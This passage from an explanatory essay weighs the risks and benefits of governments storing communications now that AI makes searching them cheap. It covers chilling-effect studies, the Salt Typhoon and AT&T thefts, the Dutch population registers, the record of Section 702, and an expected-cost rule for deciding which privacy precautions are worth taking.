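- The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a largely favourable review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, points out that the data covered only desktop computers while readers were moving to phones. A gradual move would explain a slow decline better than a sudden drop.
- An article that Strategic Study India (2016) reposted suggests that months of news about the NSA distracted people from terrorism. Distraction could explain a sudden drop.
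- The study had no true control group, because the news reached everyone at once.

Penney compared the 48 articles with others, and The Standard's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds* reports that views of articles about US security forces fell much less. This helps his case, but the news about the NSA may have sent extra readers to the articles about security forces. His survey of 415 internet users is weaker support than he suggests. Respondents rated how likely they would be to avoid the topics if they knew the government was monitoring them, and the average was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), below the midpoint.

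Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used a similar design to study Google searches. They followed 282 search terms in 11 countries, after asking people to rate how sensitive each term was. The list included Homeland Security terms, embarrassing personal terms, and neutral terms. The Signpost reports a 5% drop in sensitive searches. Priceonomics reports a drop of roughly 10% in Google's search index for terms that people thought could get them into trouble with the government. It also reports that Americans did not cut back on personally sensitive searches, such as "escorts", though users abroad did.

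*Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, accepted that there was a small effect in the United States but called one headline, which said that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, a "wild exaggeration". Google's index shows relative interest, not the number of searches, so it can't show how many people changed their behaviour.

Later researchers have mostly asked people directly. In a 2016 experiment with 255 people, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of them that the NSA monitors online activity. The reminder made those who thought such surveillance was justified less willing to express opinions they believed were unpopular. Penney surveyed more than 1,200 American internet users in a 2017 study, and about six in ten said government surveillance would make them less likely to discuss certain topics online. People often predict their own behaviour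 badly, so this is weaker evidence than his Wikipedia counts. In 2024 Daragh Murray and colleagues published interviews from Uganda and Zimbabwe, where people described withdrawing from contacts and activism for fear of surveillance. The interviews show what the harm is like where the state punishes critics, but not how common it is.

There is good evidence that some people avoided a few subjects for a while, but only weak evidence that the general public changed its habits for years. There is little research on whether AI search makes the effect larger. AI search probably changes why people feel safe, because those who assumed nobody had time to read their messages will have to rely on the law instead.

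### Stolen records

Stored communications can be leaked or stolen. Snowden leaked conversations that the NSA had intercepted. Salt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a group of hackers whom US officials link to China's government, carried out a far larger theft of phone data. In autumn 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that the group had broken into several American phone companies. It stole customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mainly in government and politics. It also copied information that the companies had handled for American investigators under court orders.

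Security engineers had warned for years that criminals and spies could use the wiretap access that American law requires phone companies to build in. Hackers linked to China broke into American phone companies, and China may have learned from the wiretap records which of its agents the FBI was watching. A White House official said in December 2024 that the hackers had listened to the calls or read the messages of probably fewer than 100 people but had taken metadata on a much larger number, many of them around Washington. CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging.

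In a separate theft in April 2024, criminals copied call and text records of nearly all AT&T's mobile customers from a cloud service. Most of the records dated from May to October 2022, so even the newest of these were about 17 months old. If AT&T had deleted them after a year, the criminals could not have taken them.

AI increases the scale of harm from theft more than from an agency's own misuse, because a thief isn't bound by retention limits, search logs or legal review. A foreign intelligence service that stole millions of emails used to have to choose a few thousand to read. At the prices calculated earlier, a model could now read them all for less than the cost of one analyst.

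### Old records under new rules

A new government or law may change what counts as proper use of records that an agency already keeps lawfully. The Dutch population registers are the best-known case. From 1936 the Netherlands required its municipalities to keep a standard card on every resident. The card included religion, which officials considered an ordinary administrative detail.

Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940. In January 1941 the occupiers ordered Jews to register with their municipalities, which could check the forms against the population register cards. Jacob Lentz, the official in charge of the registers, also designed an identity card that was very hard to forge, and his office helped compile lists of Jews. About 102,000 of the country's 140,000 Jews were killed, close to three-quarters, compared with about 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. In March 1943 members of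 the resistance attacked the Amsterdam registry with explosives and fire but destroyed only a minority of the cards.

Historians point to several causes of the high death rate among Dutch Jews besides the population registers, including the strength of the SS in the occupation government, the cooperation of local police and the scarcity of places to hide. Belgium and France also had records. But accurate registers made it much harder to live under a false name. The officials who designed the cards in the 1930s had no such use in mind.

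Changes in peacetime are much milder. In 2024 Congress required at least one agency to have rules that let it search Section 702 data for information on any foreigner applying to travel to the United States. Goitein objects that these searches require no suspicion. The change applied to messages the agencies already held, so a message a tourist sent in 2022 could count against her in 2025.

Lawmakers also worry about who will be in charge. In June 2026 President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that Democrats who had supported Section 702 then refused to renew it because they feared he would turn the data against the president's enemies. The data and the rules for using it had not changed. The Senate's Republican leader, John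 Thune, said the job needed professionals, not someone who would make it a weapon. Pulte held the post only briefly, and the fear was about what he might do with the data. According to Sledge, Democratic support has since partly recovered.

AI gives governments a new way to use stored records for persecution. A paper register is dangerous mainly because of the categories it lists, so a country can reduce the risk by not recording religion. Emails have no field for religion, politics or sexuality, but language models can often infer them from ordinary writing. A future government could therefore sort people by a category that nobody recorded or thought important when the messages were collected. Many of the inferences would be wrong, but a government willing to persecute people might act on them anyway.

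### Whether cheap reading makes repression easier

Secret police forces have always needed many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, had about 91,000 full-time staff and up to 189,000 informants in a country of 16.4 million. *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2017) notes that an earlier surveillance state could keep dossiers on only a little more than a third of its people.

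The need for staff limited repression because it was expensive and gave thousands of people a chance to refuse, leak or warn a neighbour. A government that uses software to listen needs fewer willing helpers. If everyone in a country the size of East Germany spent half an hour a day on the phone, listening to every call would take up to 1.5 million full-time staff. Software could do it for about $15,000 a day, at the prices used earlier for transcription and a small language model.

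In a 2021 study, the political scientist Xu Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance systems, and found that arrests of political activists rose and spending on public services fell. He argues that a government that can identify its opponents no longer has to buy the goodwill of everyone else. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition software after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. Both studies cover cameras and databases, not language models reading messages.

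The same evidence suggests that machines do not replace the police. Spending on public security also rose in the counties Xu studied. Xinjiang advertised about 100,000 security jobs in the year to summer 2017, while it was building its surveillance system. Officers had to collect much of the data by hand and visit the people the system flagged. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that China's surveillance still depends mainly on its organisation of police, party members and informants. He estimates that informants make up about 1% of the population.

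Israel's storage of Palestinians' calls is closer to the case in question because it includes what people said. Intelligence sources told *The Guardian* and +972 that officers had searched stored calls for reasons to detain people or for blackmail material. If this is accurate, the archive let officers choose a person first and find the grounds later, which Snowden had warned about. The military still needed soldiers to make the arrests.

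East Germany collapsed even though the Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition. In October 1989, when some 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, the security forces did not shoot. AI can remove the need for people willing to eavesdrop, but a government still needs people willing to arrest, jail or fire on others, though fewer of them if it knows exactly whom to arrest. The argument is therefore strongest for selective repression, such as jailing organisers before a protest, and weaker for holding down a whole population in revolt. In a democracy, courts, elections and newspapers are further obstacles, and evidence from China is little guide to how long they would last.

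### Plots, spies and cyberattacks

Intelligence agencies have had real successes from reading other people's messages, and some depended on stored messages. Venona is a clear example. During the Second World War, the US Army kept copies of encrypted Soviet telegrams that it could not read. Codebreakers began to read some of them in 1946, and these led investigators to the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs and to Julius Rosenberg. Some of the telegrams were several years old by then, so a strict deletion rule could have lost them.

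The arrest of Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009, is a well-known success of Section 702. The NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda email address in Pakistan when Zazi wrote to it for help with an explosives recipe. Critics argued that British police had already found the address, so investigators could probably have obtained an ordinary court order to watch it. The case supports targeting foreign suspects, but it doesn't show the value of a large archive, because the NSA read Zazi's message soon after he sent it.

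The PCLOB staff report credits Section 702 with several more recent successes:

- It helped foreign police arrest people planning an attack inspired by the Islamic State on a concert in Europe. According to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026), the Trump administration has since cited a thwarted 2024 attack on a Taylor Swift concert as an example of the law's value.
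- The FBI discovered that Iranian hackers had researched a former senior US official, and warned that person.
- The FBI learned of Chinese attempts to hack a US transport hub and alerted the operators of its networks.
- Hostile intelligence officers were trying to get information about weapons of mass destruction from an American who did not know who they were.
- Searches of the stored data, including searches for US persons, helped diplomats negotiate the release of American hostages.

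In 2023 the FBI also stopped an American who had researched specific infrastructure sites to attack. It had first identified him less than a month earlier. Staff searched the stored Section 702 data for him several times as he changed his plans and moved to other communication platforms. This case and the hostage negotiations are better evidence for keeping and searching messages than the Zazi case, because the investigators needed to look back at data the agencies already had.

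Officials often say that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. The agencies have released this figure and several others.

| Share that used Section 702 information | Source of the figure |
|---|---|
| 63% of articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025, up from 59% in 2024 | Intelligence agencies |
| 24% of the NSA's intelligence reports in 2025 | ODNI |
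| 70% of the CIA's successes against the spread of advanced weapons | The CIA's director, testifying in 2025 |
| 90% of the CIA's successful interdictions of synthetic drugs | The CIA's director, testifying in 2025 |
| 95% of the FBI's raw technical reporting on cyber threats in the second half of the 2025 budget year | ODNI |

The figure for the daily brief counts articles that contained any Section 702 information from the NSA, whether they depended on it completely or used it only to confirm a detail from other sources. The count shows that the programme is a routine source for senior officials, but not how often the information changed a decision. It also has almost no bearing on whether the FBI should need a warrant, since most of the information concerns foreigners.

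Independent reviewers have confirmed much of the general claim. In 2014 the PCLOB, with access to classified material, examined counterterrorism cases and found about 30 in which Section 702 information had first revealed an unknown terrorist or plot, mostly abroad. In 2023 the board again found the programme valuable, but its majority thought the FBI had given little justification for its millions of searches for Americans. The board's 2026 report is more positive about those searches, but it is less independent evidence because its examples came from the FBI and ODNI, and the board had only one member left after President Trump dismissed the three Democrats in 2025.

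Justice Department officials told the PCLOB staff that stricter rules might be discouraging FBI agents from running lawful searches, because of the paperwork, repeated audits and fear of punishment. The evidence is anecdotal, and nobody has identified an attack that the FBI missed for this reason. George Barnes, a former deputy director of the NSA, told CyberScoop that publishing successes also shows adversaries what the agency can do. That is a fair reason for the shortage of public examples, but without them the public has to trust the agencies or the few outsiders with clearance.

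AI could add to the benefits as well as the harms. Goitein argues against collecting more data by citing the 9/11 Commission's finding that the agencies had ample intelligence about the attacks of September 2001 but failed to share it and act on it. The finding is also a good argument for searching existing records better, which language models do. They would help most when an investigator starts from a known suspect.

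### The poor results of the phone-records programme

Official claims of success need checking. In June 2013 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said that the agency's surveillance had helped prevent more than 50 terrorist plots. Under questioning that October, he agreed that the domestic phone-records programme, which has since ended, had been critical in perhaps one or two of them.

In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A review group that President Obama had appointed found that investigators could have obtained the useful records in time with ordinary court orders.

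The PCLOB found only one case in which the programme had arguably identified an unknown terrorism suspect. The suspect, Basaaly Moalin, was a San Diego taxi driver who had helped send about $8,500 to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that the collection of his phone records had broken the law, but it upheld his conviction because the records had not tainted the evidence at his trial.

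Most of the numbers analysts looked up belonged to people who were already suspects, and the FBI could get their records from the phone companies. Holding everyone else's records added little beyond speed. The narrower system that replaced the programme did no better. It cost about $100 million between 2015 and 2019, and the PCLOB found that it gave the FBI new information only twice. One of those leads produced nothing, and the other led to a foreign intelligence investigation.

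## Whether to act as if everything is stored

In December 2024, after the Salt Typhoon thefts from American phone companies, the cybersecurity agency CISA published advice for senior officials and politicians. *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* (2024) tells them that they "should assume that all communications" between their mobile devices and internet services are at risk of interception. It also states that the hackers had compromised the private communications of "a limited number" of people. Both statements can be right, because the advice to assume a risk is about how to behave and is not an estimate of how many people were affected.

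The claim that governments store everything goes far beyond the public evidence. Acting as if they do can still be sensible, because a sender can't tell which of her messages somebody has kept and can't withdraw them afterwards. In a remark reproduced on Scoop.it, the science fiction writer David Brin, who has written about surveillance since the 1990s, calls it "intrinsically impossible to know if someone does not have information about you".

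The rule doesn't specify how she should respond. She could send the same words through a safer channel, choose different words or send nothing, and these options have very different drawbacks.

### What a precaution is worth

*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) compares the time people spend following security advice with the time they lose to attacks. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours. The average user then loses six minutes a year, or about one second a day, so advice that takes longer than that to follow takes more of users' time than the attack does. Herley, a Microsoft researcher, concluded that it is rational for people to ignore most security advice.

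The same comparison works for stored messages. A precaution is worth taking if

cost of the precaution < S × Q × H

where S is the chance that somebody stores the message, Q is the chance that somebody later finds it in a search and uses it against the sender, and H is the harm that would do. If a precaution removes only half the risk, the right-hand side halves. The figures below are invented, and Q is the hardest to estimate, because no agency publishes the numbers needed to calculate it.

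| Message | S | Q | H | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message in a casual chat | 50% | 1 in 1 million | $1,000 | 0.05 cents |
| A source's phone call to a journalist about a government secret | 90% | 1 in 10 | $500,000 | $45,000 |
| A question to a chatbot about abortion pills, in a state that bans abortion | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | $200,000 | $18 |

Someone who sends 30 casual messages a day would lose about $5.50 a year on average. If her time is worth $20 an hour, spending ten minutes once to install an encrypted app costs $3.33 and pays for itself within the year, so the rule justifies it. Pausing for one second over every message would take three hours a year, worth about $60, which the rule does not justify.

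Average losses can understate the case for caution. Herley was writing mainly about online fraud, where banks refund most losses, but no one can give back time spent in prison. A person facing a small chance of ruin may reasonably give up more than the average loss to avoid it, as people do when they buy insurance.

### A journalist's source

Recent leak investigations show why Q is high for a source. Tucker and Noveck (2026), in *Officials sought phone records of NYT journalists and their relatives in effort*, describe government subpoenas for the phone records of several reporters and some of their relatives. The subpoenas followed *New York Times* articles of 8 and 9 July about the presidential jet Qatar had given to Donald Trump, and two sought records going back to 1 January. A source who had called one of those reporters in February about something else could have appeared in those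 records.

Sources may not learn of the danger until long afterwards. In November 2025 the Justice Department asked AT&T for the call records of Matthew Cole, a freelance reporter who had co-written a New York Times article about a failed Navy SEAL mission near North Korea. A government lawyer told the newspaper's lawyers about the request a year later, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *NY Times reporter has phone records targeted in ongoing leak investigation*. The court filings don't show whether AT&T complied.

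Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said that in leak cases "reporters are not our targets" (Richer and Tucker, 2026, *Justice Department withdraws subpoenas that sought reporters' grand jury testimony, sources say*). That gives sources little reassurance, because leak investigations aim to find them.

If the source could avoid the call by spending $500 on a trip to meet the journalist, the figures in the table imply that the trip is worth it unless Q is below about 1 in 900. Calling through an encrypted app such as Signal would remove much of the same risk for almost nothing, because phone companies log ordinary calls and Signal keeps almost no records to hand over. But a source may have made the first, most revealing call before considering these precautions.

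### A medical question

There is little evidence on how often the authorities use stored messages against people in medical cases. The legal group If/When/How found more than 60 US cases between 2000 and 2021 in which the authorities investigated, arrested or charged someone over a self-managed abortion, according to The Spokesman-Review. That is about three a year, but the group thinks the true number may be much higher because many county court records are hard to get. Text messages and Google histories were used as evidence in some of the cases, and police considered homicide or murder charges in 43% of the cases, according to the study as quoted by Common Dreams (2022). In Nebraska, a teenager's Facebook messages with her mother were key evidence in a case in which both were convicted, PBS reported.

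Investigators do not usually start with the data, and even with reams of it "you need a tip", according to a comment in The 19th (2023). Q is therefore very low for a woman nobody reports and much higher for one with a hostile ex-partner. If/When/How's *Repro Legal Helpline Report 2026* (2026) describes people who threaten their partners with lawsuits over abortions. Semantic search could make tips less necessary, since an investigator could search all the stored messages for people who had discussed ending a pregnancy. If that raised Q to 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would rise from $18 to $180.

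H can also rise after she sends the message. The law review article *Prosecution for a Missed Period* (2025) warns that any evidence of pregnancy could now become evidence of a crime, because the Supreme Court's 2022 *Dobbs* decision allowed states to ban abortion. American prosecutors can't punish an act that was legal at the time, but they can use an old record to help prove something that happened later.

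S is also high for chatbots. OpenAI has asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the user accepted terms that let it disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that a growing number of Americans have had their chatbot conversations made public in court.

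At $18, it is worth spending an extra 15 minutes, or $5 of her time, to ask a doctor over an encrypted call instead. Not asking at all is probably a mistake, because going without the answer could easily cost her more than $18 in money or health.

### Kaufman and Gwern on openness

The blogger Jeff Kaufman proposes a stricter rule for different reasons. In *Preparing for Less Privacy* (2023) he advises people to "treat even nominally private things as if they might become public". His concerns include hacks, leaks and mistakes as well as governments, and things people reveal without noticing, such as the times of their messages or the background of a photo. He habitually shares many things publicly, which he thinks makes the rule easier to follow and brings useful feedback. He accepts that losing privacy does real harm, and that people often have good reasons to hide things.

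*Automated Deanonymization is Here* (2026) adds support for his view. He gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini three short passages of his unpublished writing, and each model named him as the author of every passage, though none recognised the drafts of his 2003 college applications. He concluded that the safest long-term course is not to write anonymously. For people who need to, he suggests asking a model to rephrase the text in another writer's style. That would hide the writer's own style from readers, but it would also give an AI company the original text unless the model runs on the writer's own computer.

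The pseudonymous essayist Gwern draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same technology in *You Should Write More Online*. He accepts that models can identify anonymous writers but thinks that people who go silent lose more. AI companies train their models on public text, so someone who publishes nothing has no influence on what future models know and value. He thinks people retreat because "the threats are upfront and the payoff delayed".

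His argument covers public writing, not private email, but it corrects the way people usually apply the expected-cost comparison. The comparison should include everything the writer would have gained by speaking, such as friends, work and influence. These missed gains are easy to leave out because they never appear as losses.

### Changing norms and watching the watchers

*Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, also suggests that readers start "behaving as if you're being watched". Most of the post is about what society should do when software can work out facts that people used to hide. For example, a boys' school that knew which pupils were gay could treat it as unimportant, expel them, or pretend not to know. The author, who is gay, is most wary of pretence, although he concedes that laws against discrimination depend on it. He would prefer people to become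 comfortable with harmless deviance and the criminal law to match how people behave. If most drivers exceed the speed limit by 20 miles an hour, tracking every car would make nearly everyone an offender.

This is a good argument about law, but it is harder to follow as personal advice. A commenter on the post objects that opinions people share proudly today may be taboo in 15 years, when an old record could count against them. Behaving in ways that satisfy whoever is watching now doesn't protect people from whoever watches later. For example, people who filled in Dutch population cards in 1936 could not have known that the entry for religion would matter most.

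Brin's answer is to expose the watchers as well. In his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*, he imagines two cities with cameras on every lamp post. In one, only the police receive the pictures, while in the other any citizen can view any camera, including those in the police control room. In the opening chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, he argues that it is "far too late" to keep the cameras out, so the only choice left is who controls them. He made much the same argument in 2025, crediting modern freedom to people's ability to "look back and hold the mighty accountable" (Cosmic Log, *How watching the watchers could help stop Big Brother*, 2025).

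*The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (Schneier, 2008) replied that equal exposure doesn't produce equal power. A police officer who sees someone's identity card can search databases and open a file on them, but the person gains almost nothing from seeing the officer's card. Schneier concluded that forced openness is generally good when applied to governments and bad when applied to ordinary people. Powerful people can also avoid being watched. Cosmic Log reports that the US aviation regulator changed its rules to hide flight information after celebrities such as Elon Musk and Taylor Swift objected to websites that tracked their private jets.

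For stored messages, Schneier's distinction is more useful than Brin's cities. Opening the NSA's databases to everyone would expose the Ohio woman and her supplier as well as the analysts. The public could usefully see how often the agencies search, what rules they follow and what mistakes they make.

### Objections to the rule

Critics of surveillance fear that it silences people, and a rule of acting as if watched could do the same without any surveillance. In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier and Jon Penney, whose Wikipedia study looked for this effect, argue that social change depends on people experimenting with things that are illegal or disapproved of. They give same-sex relationships and marijuana as examples. People who hid such things completely could not have shown others that those things were harmless.

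The expected-cost comparison is weak here because it counts only the sender's costs. If 10,000 women each faced the $18 risk in the table, their total expected loss would be $180,000. If they all stayed silent and each lost $50 as a result, they would lose $500,000. People who never heard about their experience might also lose something. Switching to a different channel avoids most of this damage, so the rule is much easier to defend as advice about which tools to use than as advice about what to say.

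Another objection is that the rule encourages fatalism. People who assume that governments already have everything may see no point in laws that limit collection, and Brin's "far too late" comes close to that conclusion. But after the public learned of the surveillance, Congress ended the phone-records programme, and Google and Yahoo encrypted the links that MUSCULAR had tapped. Schneier and Penney call for limits on tracking and retention, and for bans on facial recognition. People can assume that their emails are stored and still support laws to prevent it.

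The rule can't protect messages she has already sent. *Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?*, another forum post, argues that companies rarely erase data completely once it has left a user's computer, because they keep copies for legal reasons or lose track of them in internal systems. A commenter replied that European law lets people demand deletion. She can also empty her old mailbox, but the people she wrote to keep their copies.

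H is largest for people the state may detain or prosecute, so by the comparison they should give up the most. If/When/How reports that a growing number of people with vulnerable immigration status are afraid to seek any reproductive healthcare because they think it could lead to detention and family separation. Kaufman's habit of openness carries little risk for someone whose secrets would be embarrassing at worst, but it could be disastrous for these people. If they stay silent, though, they may go without medical care.

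### What people and institutions can do

The table shows which step of the original argument (collection, keeping, cheap search or weak rules) each practical measure attacks.

| Measure | Step it attacks | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end encryption | Collection | Metadata, the phones themselves and recordings that somebody may decrypt later |
| Disappearing messages | Keeping | Screenshots and intercepted copies |
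| Turning off cloud backups or encrypting them | Keeping | The other person's backup |
| Agencies collect less | Collection | Records held by companies and data brokers |
| Agencies delete sooner | Keeping | Anything an analyst has already marked as useful |
| Agencies log every machine search | Rules | Harmful searches that the rules allow |

Nothing in the table directly raises the cost of searching text by machine. That cost will probably keep falling, so the only defence is to leave less text to search.

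Individuals can protect their communications today without anyone's permission, and these measures also work against foreign hackers and officials who ignore the rules. CISA suggests encrypted apps and disappearing messages, and advises checking what metadata an app stores. It also tells iPhone users to switch off the setting that sends an ordinary text when Apple's encrypted service is unavailable. It advises against personal VPNs because they only move the risk from the internet provider to the VPN company.

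Most people pay too little attention to the copies of their data stored in the cloud. The government secretly searched months of emails, messages and files in the Google and Twitter accounts of the journalist Tim Burke, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *DOJ’s secret search of journalist’s accounts omitted press law*.

Encryption also doesn't protect messages if an attacker gets into the account or the phone. FBI and CISA officials have warned of a phishing campaign against users of encrypted messaging apps. An earlier CISA alert, summarised by the National Law Review, describes QR codes that trick people into linking an attacker's device to their account. The targets included officials and civil society groups.

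Institutions can protect people who have never thought about any of this, and can deal with records that already exist. The benefit of earlier deletion is easy to estimate. If the chance that somebody searches for a record and misuses it is h in each year, the chance over T years is

Q = 1 − (1 − h)^T

If h is 1%, Q is 1% for a record that an agency keeps for one year, 4.9% for five years and 26% for thirty. Cutting retention from five years to one would therefore remove about four-fifths of the risk without the sender doing anything.

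Logging leaves the records in place but raises the chance of catching someone who misuses them. To cover AI, a log would have to include a model's own searches and the records it reads. Someone independent also has to read the log.

App companies can also do a lot. If WhatsApp made encrypted backups the default, it would protect both sides of a conversation, including people who never open their settings.
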